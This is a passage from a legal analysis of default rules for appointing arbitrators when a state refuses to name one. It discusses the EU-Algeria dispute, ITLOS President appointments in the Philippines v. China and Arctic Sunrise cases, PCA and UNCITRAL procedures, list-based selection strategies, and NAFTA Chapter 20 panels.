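In June 2024 the EU began a new procedure by requesting consultations. Freshfields' *EU initiates second dispute settlement procedure with Algeria* describes this as the second procedure under the agreement. The EU objected to an import licensing system that it considered virtually equivalent to a ban on some products, and to a complete ban on imports of marble and ceramics. It also objected to a cap on foreign ownership of importing companies and to rules that favoured local production, including one that required vehicle makers to use a rising share of local products, up to 30% after five years.

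While talks were still under way, the EU's trade commissioner told the European Parliament that a request for an arbitration panel was a possible next step (Šefčovič, *Parliamentary question*, 2025). The EU made that request on 16 July 2025 (MLex, *EU takes Algeria to arbitration over trade and investment barriers*, 2025) and appointed Isabelle Van Damme, a professor of international economic law, as arbitrator (Export Compliance Daily, *EU Opens Arbitration Proceedings Against Algeria Over Trade Restrictions*, 2025). More than four years after its first notice, the EU was again waiting for Algeria to name the second arbitrator. This time the two months ended in mid-September 2025.

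By late 2026 there was no public report that Algeria had appointed an arbitrator or that a panel had been formed, though the two sides could be keeping an appointment quiet. The public evidence suggests a stalemate. In July 2026 the Algerian president, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, asked Spain's prime minister to play a "positive role" with the EU. Idir (2026), in *Pourquoi Alger a demandé à Madrid de jouer un « rôle positif »*, reports that the Association Council had not met since 2020, which was before the EU's first notice. The Council is responsible for appointing the third arbitrator. Unless it can do so without meeting, the panel would still be one member short even if Algeria made its own appointment.

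Algeria, for its part, complains that the agreement no longer suits its economy. Tebboune pressed for a revision in a broadcast interview later that month, citing the country's diversifying production, according to allAfrica's *Le président de la République souligne l'importance de la révision de l'accord* (2026). A government that wants a new text has good reason to prefer negotiations to a ruling on the old one. This does not prove that Algeria is withholding an appointment as a tactic, and the EU also remains open to a negotiated solution. But if negotiations fail, the agreement gives the EU no further step it can take alone.

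### Oversight or choice

A treaty that requires each party to appoint an arbitrator but doesn't provide for a refusal looks like a drafting mistake. The 1950 opinions contain some support for that view. The Court observed that drafters had very often provided for a failure to agree on the third arbitrator, but only exceptionally for a party's refusal to appoint its own. Read knew of no recorded case, in about a century and a half of arbitration clauses, in which a party had tried to avoid arbitration by such a refusal. Drafters tend to write rules for problems they have seen, and this one had hardly ever arisen.

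Read rejected the idea that the drafters of the peace treaties had made an oversight. He believed that they knew how the Permanent Court interpreted such clauses and trusted judges to make theirs work. He also noted that no state had told the Court that a party was free to prevent arbitration by not appointing anyone. Even Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had not argued this, although governments that had bargained for a veto would naturally have done so.

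The evidence for a deliberate choice comes mostly from the Commission's debates and from what governments did afterwards. Spiropoulos said states wanted to keep the freedom not to appoint. The drafters of the peace treaties could also have copied a default rule from Article 23 of the General Act, a treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Scelle took his rule from that article, which dated from 1928 and was nearly 20 years old when the peace treaties were drafted. When the Commission later offered governments a general rule, they declined to be bound by it. However, none of this shows what the negotiators of any particular treaty intended, and a government may reject a worldwide convention but accept the same rule in a treaty with one neighbour.

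Before July 1950, a drafter could reasonably have hoped, as Read supposed, that a court would fill the gap. The agreement with Algeria came into force 55 years after the ICJ had refused to do so and 47 years after the Model Rules supplied tested wording for the remedy, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Copying is a better one, since negotiators often reuse a clause from the last agreement, and the gap could survive without anyone choosing to keep it. But Article 100 also keeps outsiders away from all three seats and leaves the neutral one to a political body, which looks more like governments wanting to keep control of the process than an oversight.

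Both explanations can be true of the same treaty. One side may want binding arbitration and the other may want a way out, and a clause with a duty but no default rule lets both sign. A complainant gains little from knowing which explanation applies, because on the ICJ's approach a court will not supply the missing rule in either case. The question is more useful during negotiations. If one government proposes a default rule, a partner that simply overlooked the problem has little reason to refuse, although it may want a different appointing authority.

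## Appointments by the President of the Law of the Sea Tribunal

The law of the sea convention has a default rule for filling empty seats, which the EU's agreement with Algeria lacks. If the respondent appoints nobody, or the two sides cannot agree on the neutral members, the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) can fill every seat except the complainant's. In 2013 the Philippines used this rule against China, and the Netherlands used it against Russia. Both complainants got a full tribunal even though China and Russia refused to take part.

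### The five seats and the list

The procedure is in Article 3 of the convention's Annex VII, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Objection to the Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* (2025) quotes in full. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, in The Hague, has administered all but one of the Annex VII arbitrations. Paragraphs (a) to (d) set up a five-member tribunal, with one arbitrator from each side and three neutral members whom the parties choose together, one of whom presides. The parties may agree to depart from any part of the article.

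Paragraph (e) makes the ITLOS President the appointing authority for any of the last four seats that the parties leave empty, unless they agree that another person or a third state will make the appointment. If the President is a national of one of the parties, or cannot act, the power passes to the next most senior ITLOS judge who is available and not a national of either party. ITLOS has needed this substitute once, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia over coastal rights in the Black Sea. According to Petrig, the Vice-President made the appointments. The President, Vladimir Golitsyn, could not make them because he was Russian, as a United Nations list of the judges from that period shows.

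The President must choose from a list that the UN Secretary-General keeps. Each state that has joined the convention may nominate four people with experience in maritime affairs and a reputation for fairness, competence and integrity. The nominees do not have to be its own nationals. Mongolia, for example, nominated Rüdiger Wolfrum of Germany and Jean-Pierre Cot of France.

Each state nominates people to this list on its own, and a name stays there until the state that nominated it withdraws it. One government therefore cannot make the list lapse by ceasing to cooperate, as it could with a roster that needs every party's consent. If the respondent has nominated nobody, the President can still choose from other states' nominees.

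Presidents have not always chosen from the list. Petrig cites a 2017 article by Jianjun Gao, which records that some of the President's appointees were not on the list or joined it only after their appointment. A 2014 table of tribunals by Beckman and Bernard includes examples of both. None of the three people the President appointed in Argentina's case against Ghana over a detained warship was on the list. James Kateka and Albert Hoffmann joined the list two to three years after the President appointed them in a case between Mauritius and Britain.

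When both governments take part, as Argentina and Ghana did, they can consent to an arbitrator who is not on the list. A respondent that stays away has not consented, so appointing someone unlisted would allow the argument that the tribunal was never validly formed. In the cases against China and Russia, the President appointed only arbitrators from the list.

The President's appointees must all have different nationalities, and none may be a national of either party, live in its territory or work for it.

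The President must also consult the parties but does not need their consent. In the Philippines' case, President Shunji Yanai consulted both governments by letter and then made the appointments, although China had rejected the whole proceeding. If Article 3 had required the parties' agreement at this stage, China could have blocked the tribunal by not answering the letter.

### The timetable

The periods in Article 3 run from the day the respondent receives the notice. In the table, that is day 0.

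| Seat | The parties' own deadline | Last day to ask the ITLOS President | Last day for the President to appoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complainant's | in the notice | none | none |
| Respondent's | day 30 | day 44 (complainant only) | day 74 |
| Three neutral members, one of them presiding | day 60 | day 74 (either party) | day 104 |

The respondent's seat can therefore stay empty for at most 30 + 14 + 30 = 74 days, and the neutral seats for at most 60 + 14 + 30 = 104. The two periods overlap, so the whole tribunal should be in place by day 104. The respondent's silence can only delay the case, and the complainant knows that limit from the start.

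The complainant need not use the 14 days included in each total. If it writes to the President as soon as the parties' deadline has passed, the limits fall to about 60 and 90 days, and the respondent cannot lengthen them.

But the two-week window binds the complainant too. Under Article 3, a request for the neutral members "shall be made within two weeks", but the article specifies no consequence for a late one. The arbitrators in another case between Ukraine and Russia described the window in 2024 as a possible limiting deadline, and Ukraine let it pass only after Russia had promised not to rely on it. A complainant that missed the window could probably send a new notice and start again, with a delay of some months.

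This window is a weakness in an otherwise strong rule. Suppose that on day 70 states A and B seem close to agreeing on names for the neutral seats. A has four days left to ask the President to make the appointments, or it risks losing the right to ask, even if two more weeks of talks would have produced arbitrators both sides trusted. A respondent could exploit the rule by keeping the talks going until day 75. The window protects nobody in particular, and a treaty could let the complainant ask at any time after the parties' deadline.

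The 104-day figure also holds only if the President acts on time and the parties have not changed the procedure. In the *Duzgit Integrity* case, the ITLOS President filled São Tomé's seat 66 days after the date of Malta's notice, but did not appoint the presiding arbitrator until day 142. The two governments may have agreed to take longer to choose one, as Article 3 allows.

### The Philippines against China

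The Philippines brought its case on 22 January 2013. It challenged China's claim to historic rights in the South China Sea, the legal status of certain reefs and islands, and some of China's conduct there. Two ITLOS press releases, *Arbitrators Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings* (2013) and *New Arbitrator and President Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings* (2013), give most of the dates below. Day counts run from the date of the notice.

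| Date in 2013 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 0 | The Philippines sends its notice and appoints Wolfrum |
| 19 February | 28 | China rejects the notice and returns it |
| 22 February | 31 | The Philippines asks Yanai to fill China's seat |
| 18–24 March | 55–61 | Yanai appoints Stanislaw Pawlak (Poland) |
| 25 March | 62 | The Philippines asks Yanai to fill the three neutral seats |
| 24 April | 92 | Yanai appoints Cot, Alfred Soons (Netherlands) and Chris Pinto (Sri Lanka), with Pinto presiding |
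| 27 May | 125 | The Philippines reports that Pinto has stepped down |
| 21 June | 150 | Yanai appoints Thomas Mensah (Ghana) to preside |

The Inquirer's *Sea tribunal names judge to PH arbitration case vs China* (2013) gives the week of Pawlak's appointment. The Philippines made each request within two days of the parties' deadline, so the tribunal had five arbitrators on day 92 instead of day 104. Yanai took the full 30 days to appoint the neutral members. When Pinto left, Yanai filled his seat under the same default rule, 25 days after the Philippines' letter.

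China never took part. The tribunal still issued its final award on 12 July 2016, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's case page for *The South China Sea Arbitration*. Forming the tribunal took three months of a case that lasted about three and a half years.

China's absence might have stopped the case at the appointment stage in one way. In 2006 China had used an option in the convention to exclude some kinds of disputes, including those over sea boundaries, from compulsory procedures. Craig Allen, of the University of Washington, suggested that the ITLOS President might first consider an objection based on this exclusion and refuse to appoint anyone. Opinio Juris' *What Happens if China Tries to Boycott UNCLOS Arbitration?* (2013), a post on an international law blog, reported his suggestion and called it plausible but not the most natural reading of Article 3.

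A reader of the post argued more convincingly that the arbitral tribunal, not the official who appoints its members, should decide whether it has jurisdiction. Article 9 of the annex requires the tribunal to satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction when a party is absent, and the convention elsewhere provides that a tribunal decides disputes about its own jurisdiction. If the President could decide the point first, a respondent could win on jurisdiction before any tribunal existed to hear the complainant's reply. Yanai made the appointments, and the arbitrators dealt with jurisdiction in a separate award.

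China could have appointed its own arbitrator without giving up its objection, since respondents often take part in a case to contest jurisdiction. It could even have chosen Zhiguo Gao, a Chinese judge at ITLOS. Pawlak took the seat instead. He was a neutral member whom China had not chosen, although some press and blog reports described him as representing China.

### The Netherlands against Russia

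Later that year Russian authorities boarded the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship under the Dutch flag, and detained the people aboard. The Netherlands sent its notice on 4 October 2013 and appointed Soons. Russia announced on 22 October that it would not participate. The ITLOS President then filled the other four seats with Alberto Székely of Mexico, Janusz Symonides of Poland, Henry Burmester of Australia and Mensah, who again presided.

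Until the arbitrators are in place, ITLOS itself can order provisional measures, which temporarily protect the parties' rights. The Netherlands asked it to order the release of the ship and crew, and ITLOS granted provisional measures on 22 November, day 49, when the parties still had 11 days left to agree on the neutral members.

A similar power in the inspection treaty would let state A seek an order protecting the disputed site while the arbitrators were still being chosen. State B might disobey, but it could not prevent the order by keeping the tribunal from forming.

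An appointing authority can fill the seat when a respondent refuses to name an arbitrator, but the tribunal's job is still harder without the respondent's arguments. At the hearing on provisional measures, ITLOS heard only the Dutch account of the ship's arrest. David Anderson, a judge ad hoc in the case, complained that the judges had to piece together Russia's position from diplomatic notes, legislation and court decisions, which were incomplete and partly inconsistent. Judges Wolfrum and Kelly added that publicly available facts could not fully make up for hearing only one side.

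### How often the President appoints

States started more than 20 cases under Annex VII between 1994 and mid-2025. Fifteen went ahead as arbitrations, and Petrig counts another eight that the parties agreed to move to ITLOS, so no respondent appears to have stopped a case by withholding an appointment.

ITLOS Presidents appointed members of nine of the 15 tribunals, and the Vice-President did so for a tenth. The parties filled all the seats themselves in the other five. Beckman and Bernard's table, which covers the first 12 tribunals, shows that the President made appointments in only one of the five arbitrations that began before 2005. Combined with Petrig's totals, the table implies that the President or Vice-President made appointments in nine of the ten that followed.

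Up to 2014, the President had appointed members of seven tribunals. In three of them, the respondent (China, Russia or São Tomé) had not appointed an arbitrator. In the other four, the respondents (Singapore, India, Britain and Ghana) had each appointed one, and the President filled only the neutral seats because the parties had not agreed on who should take them. Boycotts therefore explain only some of the appointments, since governments that were willing to arbitrate also relied on the default rule.

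The rule may have made agreement less likely, because a government that expects the President to choose respectable people has little reason to accept its opponent's candidate. Alternatively, the later disputes may have been more bitter. Fifteen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but the difference hardly matters to a complainant, since it gets a tribunal either way.

### Criticism of the President's choices

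Once one official appoints most of the arbitrators, the argument shifts from whether there will be a tribunal to who is on it. Three days after the Philippines sent its notice, a post on Opinio Juris predicted the first complaint. If China stayed away, Yanai, a Japanese diplomat and jurist, would choose four of the five arbitrators while Japan was itself in dispute with China over islands in the East China Sea. The post called Yanai well respected and did not suggest that he would be unfair, but raised a concern about how the appointments would look in China.

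The rule on substitutes did not help, because it excludes only nationals of the two parties. Benjamin Davis, who commented on the post, defended the default rule as standard and noted that China could still appoint its own arbitrator. This fully answers the objection for China's own seat but only partly for the three neutral seats, because China could have prevented Yanai from filling those only if the Philippines had agreed on the names or on another appointing authority.

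Davis also suspected that the Philippines had considered Yanai's nationality when it decided to go ahead. He gave no evidence, but the incentive exists. ITLOS judges elect their President for three years, so a complainant that can wait has some influence over who appoints the arbitrators. A treaty could also disqualify a President whose own country has a related dispute with one of the parties. But someone would have to decide which disputes were related, and a respondent could use that question to cause the delay that the rule is meant to prevent.

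A second complaint was that Yanai had chosen nobody from East or Southeast Asia. Opinio Juris' *Game On! ITLOS President Appoints Final 3 Members of Philippines-China Tribunal* (2013) called this surprising and favored appointing one Chinese and one Philippine arbitrator. Another commenter, Wim Muller, pointed out that Article 3(e) forbids the President to appoint a national of either party. The tribunal did at first include Pinto, from Sri Lanka. After Mensah replaced him, it had four Europeans and one Ghanaian, as the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *An Update on the Philippines China UNCLOS Arbitration* (2013) noted.

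The list gave Yanai few Asian candidates. By August 2014 only five Asian states had nominated anyone, and their 12 nominees included two Europeans nominated by Mongolia. Neither China nor the Philippines had used its right to nominate. But Indonesia had four nominees and South Korea had one, so Yanai probably still had some choice.

Presidents in general do not seem to favour Europeans more than governments do, either. Beckman and Bernard's table lists 62 appointments, including replacements. Presidents made 24 and chose Europeans 10 times (42%). The parties, alone or by agreement, made the other 38 and chose Europeans 15 times (39%). The President's four appointees in the *Arctic Sunrise* case came from four continents. Yanai's choices for the South China Sea look more like an unlucky result in one very prominent case than a pattern among Presidents.

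States can also change the pool by nominating people. In February 2026 the ITLOS President, Tomas Heidar, appointed Nguyen Hong Thao of Viet Nam to an empty seat in a case between Ukraine and Russia, as ITLOS's *New Arbitrator Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings Instituted by Ukraine* (2026) records. Viet Nam had no nominees in 2014 but had since put him on the list. His university's announcement, Ho Chi Minh City University of Law's *ULAW Lecturer Becomes the First Southeast Asian Arbitrator*, complains that Western experts have dominated these tribunals. (Its claim that he is the first from the region overlooks Florentino Feliciano of the Philippines, whom the parties chose for a dispute over tuna fishing in 1999.)

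The third criticism is that Presidents appoint their own colleagues. Wolfrum, Pawlak and Cot were serving ITLOS judges when they joined the South China Sea tribunal, although the Philippines had chosen Wolfrum. The table gives this criticism some support. Serving or former ITLOS judges received 10 of the Presidents' 24 appointments (42%), compared with 10 of the parties' 38 (26%). But the numbers are small, and a President knows the abilities of colleagues better than those of strangers on a list.

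Appointing ITLOS judges as arbitrators may help keep interpretations of the convention consistent. Petrig reports that ITLOS and the arbitral tribunals have interpreted it in relative harmony, and thinks one reason is arguably that many arbitrators have also been ITLOS judges. But a respondent that distrusts ITLOS may also distrust arbitrators who have been its judges, especially if the respondent joined the convention expecting arbitration to be an alternative to that court. During the negotiations, the Soviet bloc opposed judicial settlement and pressed for arbitration. A President could reduce this distrust by appointing no more than one serving judge to any tribunal, which Article 3 does not prohibit.

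## The PCA Secretary-General and other outside appointing authorities

The ITLOS President fills empty seats only in disputes under the law of the sea convention. Governments that want similar protection in another treaty often choose the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) for this role.

### What the PCA does

States founded the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) by treaty in 1899. It is an intergovernmental organisation whose staff in The Hague provide the secretariat for tribunals that the parties form for each case. Despite its name, it has no standing bench of judges. According to the PCA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its staff handled 251 cases in 2025. Only eight were arbitrations between states, and nearly all the others arose from investment treaties, investment laws or contracts with public bodies.

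The Secretary-General chooses arbitrators himself if a treaty or the parties name him as appointing authority. If the parties have adopted certain arbitration rules but have not agreed on an appointing authority, he designates one, and that person or institution chooses the arbitrators.

In 2025 the PCA Secretary-General handled 46 requests, the fewest in five years, though the annual number has not exceeded 58 since 2021. Nineteen asked him to designate an appointing authority and 16 asked him to appoint an arbitrator. Most of the rest were challenges to arbitrators. He did not decline any request for an appointment. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026) told the United Nations that the office had received more than a thousand requests in all by June 2026.

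Much of this work arises because respondents fail to appoint an arbitrator. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Spotlight on the PCA's Appointing Authority Activities* (2019) reports that 54% of requests for an arbitrator since 2005 concerned the second arbitrator, whom the respondent normally appoints. The figures do not separate disputes between states from other disputes, which are probably far more numerous. They are good evidence that the office acts when asked, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to pressure from a powerful government.

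### From the notice to a full tribunal

The second job comes from the arbitration rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2021). The Commission wrote them with commercial disputes in mind, but states can adopt them too. Suppose the inspection treaty between states A and B adopts them, provides for three arbitrators and names no appointing authority.

State A can name its arbitrator and propose one or more appointing authorities in its notice of arbitration. State B then has 30 days to appoint its own arbitrator and agree on an authority. If B does neither, A asks the PCA Secretary-General to designate an authority, then asks that authority to appoint B's arbitrator. The two arbitrators have 30 days to agree on a president. If they fail, the authority appoints the president.

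The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Arbitration Rules* (2025) adapt this procedure for disputes involving states. They omit the designation step because the Secretary-General is the appointing authority from the start. They also allow for five arbitrators, in which case the two party-appointed arbitrators choose the other three, whereas under Annex VII the governments choose them.

| Step | UNCITRAL rules, no authority agreed | PCA rules |
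|---|---|---|
| B may appoint its arbitrator | 30 days | 30 days |
| The Secretary-General designates an authority | no fixed limit | not needed |
| The authority fills B's seat | 30 days, then A can seek a substitute | no fixed limit |
| The two arbitrators try to agree on a president | 30 days | 30 days, unless the PCA sets another period |
| The authority appoints the president | 30 days, then A can seek a substitute | no fixed limit |

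Under the UNCITRAL rules, the fixed periods add up to 120 days, plus the time the Secretary-General takes to designate an authority. Under the PCA rules they add up to only 60 days, but the Secretary-General has no deadline for either appointment. He must choose a president "as promptly as possible", and the rules provide no substitute for him. So unlike Annex VII, neither set of rules gives A a certain final date, although B cannot extend the process indefinitely by staying silent. A treaty can solve this problem by setting its own deadline, which Falls says the Secretary-General will follow.

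A simpler design sets one deadline for the whole tribunal. *ACIA-Section B*, part of the investment agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), covers claims by investors against states. It lets either side ask the appointing authority to fill every empty seat at once if the tribunal is incomplete 75 days after a claim. Under such a rule, A would not have to wait for B's seat to be filled before the time for choosing a president began.

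B has little to gain from procedural objections. Under both the UNCITRAL and PCA rules, an argument about whether A's notice was adequate, or about B's failure to answer it, does not delay the formation of the tribunal, and the arbitrators settle it later.

B might also argue that the Secretary-General has no power to act. Before he proceeds, he checks whether the papers appear, *prima facie*, to give him the power to appoint. He does not decide whether the tribunal has jurisdiction. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Secretary-General as Appointing Authority* lists what A must send, including the arbitration clause, the notice with the date B received it, and a fee of 3,000 euros. A clause that names the Secretary-General easily passes this check, but the EU could not expect its agreement with Algeria to pass, because it gives no outsider a role.

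The Secretary-General uses his own judgement when he fills a respondent's seat, and he may choose anyone, on or off the PCA's lists. He considers the subject of the dispute, the languages involved and each candidate's nationality, experience and availability. Every candidate must check for conflicts of interest. The rules only advise him to consider a nationality other than the parties', a looser limit than the one on the ITLOS President.

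If these steps still produce no tribunal, both sets of rules let the appointing authority, at either party's request, constitute the whole tribunal itself and, if it chooses, revoke appointments already made. A could therefore lose its own arbitrator, which cannot happen when the ITLOS President fills the empty seats.

### Choosing a president from a list

The appointing authority normally uses a list to choose a president or sole arbitrator. It sends both sides the same names, at least three, and each side has 15 days to strike out those it objects to and rank the rest. Neither side sees the other's reply. The authority then appoints someone both sides have accepted, following their order of preference.

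Suppose the authority sends A and B seven names, and the two states have agreed that each may strike three. The rules do not say how to combine the two states' rankings, so this example uses a common method, in which the candidate with the lowest total wins.

| Candidate | State A | State B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | struck | out |
| Q | 2 | struck | out |
| R | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 7 |
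| T | struck | struck | out |
| U | struck | 1 | out |
| V | struck | 4 | out |

Only R and S remain. R is A's third choice and B's second, which gives R the lower total, so R becomes president. Each state has kept out the three people it liked least.

If B does not reply within 15 days, the authority has only A's list. Under the rules, it chooses from the names approved "on the lists returned to it", which on the natural reading means P, A's first choice. The authority still considered P suitable for both sides, but B has lost its chance to strike the name. If B had also left its own seat empty, the tribunal would consist of A's appointee, a neutral member in B's seat, and a president whom A ranked first out of seven.

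The cap on strikes matters because the rules do not limit how many names a party can strike. Without a cap, B could strike all seven names, and the authority would then appoint a president directly. B would delay the case by a few weeks and give up its influence over the choice, but it could not stop the appointment.

If each side can strike *k* of *n* names, at least *n* − 2*k* names remain. With seven names and three strikes each, at least one always remains. The PCA often asks the parties to accept a limit of "50 percent minus one", which is slightly stricter. Under that limit, each side could strike three of eight names, leaving at least two.

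At the parties' joint request, the Secretary-General has also used other methods. In one, the parties rank the names but cannot strike any. In another, he picks from a shortlist the parties have agreed on. He has also chosen presidents entirely at his discretion. Of these methods, only the last requires nothing more from a respondent once it has consented.

### How parties game the list

The example assumed that both states reported their preferences honestly. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) examines what happens when parties do not. In the paper's model, two parties receive a list of *n* names, where *n* is odd. Each party strikes (*n* − 1)/2 names and ranks the rest. The remaining candidate with the best combined rank is selected, and a lottery breaks ties. Each party knows the other's true preferences.

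If both parties rank the candidates honestly, this procedure never selects someone when both would have preferred another candidate, and neither party gets anyone below the middle of its own ranking. But a party can sometimes get a candidate it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

Suppose there are five candidates and each side has two strikes. A's order is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and B's is *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*. If both are honest, they strike *d* and *e*, and a lottery decides between *a* and *b*. But A can strike *b* instead of *d*, since it expects B to strike *d* anyway. If B stays honest, *a* wins outright. B can reason the same way and strike *a*. If both do this, *c* becomes the arbitrator, although both sides preferred *a* and *b* to *c*.

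de Clippel and colleagues proved that this weakness is not peculiar to strike-and-rank. No procedure in which both sides submit their choices at the same time can guarantee both good results when the parties act strategically. They proposed taking turns instead. One party picks a shortlist of (*n* + 1)/2 names, and the other chooses the arbitrator from it.

In the seven-name example, A knows that B's four favourites are U, R, S and V, and A likes R best of those. A would therefore shortlist R with P, Q and T, the three people B likes least, and B would choose R. If B moves first, it shortlists R with T, U and V, and A chooses R. In other cases the order of moves can matter more, so the parties might toss a coin to decide who goes first.

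In an experiment, 70 New York University students used strike-and-rank and 88 used shortlists. Each student played 40 rounds with changing partners and earned up to a dollar a round, depending on which of five options was chosen. The experiment used four pairs of preferences for the partners, ranging from completely opposed to partly aligned.

| Preferences of the two players | Honest lists under strike-and-rank | Bad outcomes, strike-and-rank | Bad outcomes, shortlist |
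|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with a shared second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Mixed | 26% | 21% | 10% |

An outcome counts as bad here if it lacks at least one of the two good results. Shortlists did better in every row, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. In that row, some first movers left out the obvious compromise and offered their own favourite alongside two options that were bad for everyone. Some of their partners then picked one of the bad options, apparently to punish them, even though the partners also lost money by doing so.

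There is less evidence from real disputes. Public employers and unions in New Jersey used strike-and-rank lists between 1985 and 1996. In 249 instances, the same employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two different cases without having worked with either in between, and in about a third of these it reversed their order. The reversals fit strategic behaviour, but an employer might also have thought that a different arbitrator suited the second case.

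Governments may be better placed than the students to game a list, because an arbitrator's published decisions and earlier appointments help each side guess whom the other will strike, even if the replies are hidden. Gaming still produces a president, but one whom both sides like less. The shortlist requires both parties to act in turn, which is a worse defect for a complainant facing a respondent that wants no tribunal. If B must move first and stays silent, A has nothing to choose from unless the treaty gives B's move to someone else. Strike-and-rank works even if a party stays silent, without any extra rule.

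### Other appointing authorities

Treaties also give appointing power to other officials, who differ in their likelihood of acting, neutrality and speed.

| Authority | Willingness to act | Neutrality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA Secretary-General | regular part of the job | no substitute under the PCA rules if he shares a party's nationality | no deadline in the PCA rules |
| ICJ President | occasional | a judge, whom treaties often replace if he is a national of a party | depends on the treaty |
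| UN Secretary-General | duty clear in some treaties, little practice | relies on powerful states for the post | up to two months a seat in one major treaty |
| WTO Director-General | uncertain outside the WTO | serves members on both sides of a dispute | no record under regional agreements by 2022 |
| Chair of a joint committee | depends on who holds the chair | an official of one of the parties | about a week in the poultry case |

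A treaty between two governments does not bind any of the first four, so naming one of them does not guarantee that he or she will act. The ICJ advises governments to ask its President before naming the office in a treaty. This is of limited help because Presidents serve three-year terms and a dispute may arise decades later. Neither the Court's Statute nor its Rules set out this role. Falls reports that the Court does not disclose how often its Presidents perform it, and that the role must not interfere with the Court's own work. Some investment treaties ask the President to appoint within 30 days and pass the task to the Vice-President if the President cannot be regarded as neutral.

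Environmental treaties often name the UN Secretary-General as the appointing authority. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, a state that has accepted arbitration has two months to appoint its arbitrator. If it does not, the other side can ask the Secretary-General to fill the seat within two more months. The same two periods then apply to the appointment of the tribunal's president. A silent respondent could therefore delay the tribunal for about eight months, roughly twice as long as under the UNCITRAL rules. The clause avoids the defect in the 1947 peace treaties because it lets the Secretary-General fill the respondent's own seat.

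The UN Secretary-General's independence is a more delicate matter, because each permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for the post, including an incumbent seeking a second term. The Secretary-General would not necessarily favour a permanent member when appointing an arbitrator, but a small state bringing a case against one might prefer an official whose reappointment its opponent cannot veto.

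Several Asia-Pacific trade agreements, including the one between China and New Zealand, name the WTO Director-General as an appointing authority. The Director-General often appoints panelists in the WTO's own disputes. But Falls found in 2022 that no Director-General had ever appointed anyone under a regional agreement or taken a public position on whether to do so. He confirmed this with one current and one former senior official of the WTO's secretariat. Few disputes had arisen under these agreements, so this does not show that a Director-General would refuse, but a complainant relying on such a clause would be the first to test it.

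A treaty's own joint committee can act quickly, and its members are at least officials of governments that the treaty binds. However, the respondent may hold the chair. Under the free trade agreement between South Korea and Chile, the two states take turns chairing the commission, and the chairperson fills empty seats on the panel. A chairperson from the respondent state may not appoint anyone. The agreement that the EU used in the poultry case also rotates its chair each year, so the quick draw by lot in that case depended partly on an official being willing to make it.

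The committee under Canada's agreement with the EU has two co-chairs, one from each side, and decides by mutual consent. It is unclear from the text whether one co-chair can draw the names alone. If both must agree, the respondent can block the draw. The EU's agreement with Japan removes this doubt by giving the task to the complainant's co-chair. That official is not neutral, but this matters less because the official has little discretion and must choose from a roster and draw the panel's chair by lot.

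### When the appointing authority does not act

Even a willing and experienced institution can delay appointments. The World Bank has appointing powers under the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan. In December 2016 it paused both the neutral expert procedure India had requested and the arbitration Pakistan had requested. It made the appointments only in October 2022, almost six years later.

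The usual protection is a fallback chain, in which a second authority takes over if the first does not act. Under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, the WTO Director-General makes the missing appointments, and if the Director-General fails to act, a party may ask the PCA Secretary-General to make them. Falls considered this arrangement unique among the agreements he studied. It suits the Director-General's uncertain position because a complainant can try that office first and still have another authority to turn to.

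However, if the first authority does not act, the complainant may have to wait until that authority's time limit expires before turning to the PCA Secretary-General, who has more experience. RCEP's governments could have named the Secretary-General first, but they may have preferred an official who knows trade law or whom their trade ministries already deal with.

A chain of appointing authorities also needs a clear rule for when the first authority has failed, because an official who keeps consulting the parties may never formally refuse. Under the UNCITRAL rules, a party can ask for a substitute after 30 days without an appointment, whatever the reason. The complainant does not have to prove that the authority is unwilling, and the respondent cannot delay the change by asking for more consultations.

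The last appointing authority in a chain has no substitute. Under both RCEP and the UNCITRAL rules, the chain leads back to the PCA Secretary-General, and the PCA's own rules rely on the Secretary-General from the start. Many treaties therefore depend on one office in The Hague as their final safeguard. The office has earned that position through long practice, but a treaty that relies on it should still specify who acts if the post is vacant or the Secretary-General is a national of one of the parties.

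## Why NAFTA Chapter 20 panels stalled

NAFTA, the former trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States, named no outside appointing authority. If a respondent chose no panelists, the agreement relied on a draw from a roster that all three governments had to approve. In August 2000 Mexico requested a panel in a dispute with the United States over sugar, but no panelists were ever appointed.

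### The selection procedure

Chapter 20 of NAFTA dealt with disputes between the three governments. A complainant first had to request consultations, and then a meeting of the Free Trade Commission, which had a cabinet-level representative from each government. If the Commission met but did not resolve the dispute within 30 days, the complainant could request a panel, which the Commission then had to establish.

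A newly established panel had no members. Article 2009 required the governments to set up a roster of up to 30 potential panelists by 1 January 1994 and to appoint them by consensus for renewable three-year terms.

Article 2011 covered the choice of the five panelists. The days in the table run from the request for a panel.

| Step | Deadline | If a side does not act | Effect of having no roster |
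|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides agree on a chair | day 15 | a lot decides which side selects the chair | none |
| The side chosen by lot selects a chair who is not its own citizen | day 20 | no rule | the other side can veto the choice |
| Each side selects two citizens of the other side | 15 days after the chair's selection, so day 35 at the latest | a lot fills the seats from roster members of the right nationality | each side can veto the other's choices, and there are no names to draw |

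The vetoes in the last column were peremptory challenges. Panelists "normally" came from the roster, but a side could propose someone who wasn't on it. The other side then had 15 days to veto that person, and NAFTA set no limit on the number of vetoes. A complainant could avoid the veto by choosing from the roster, but when there was no roster, every candidate was open to veto.

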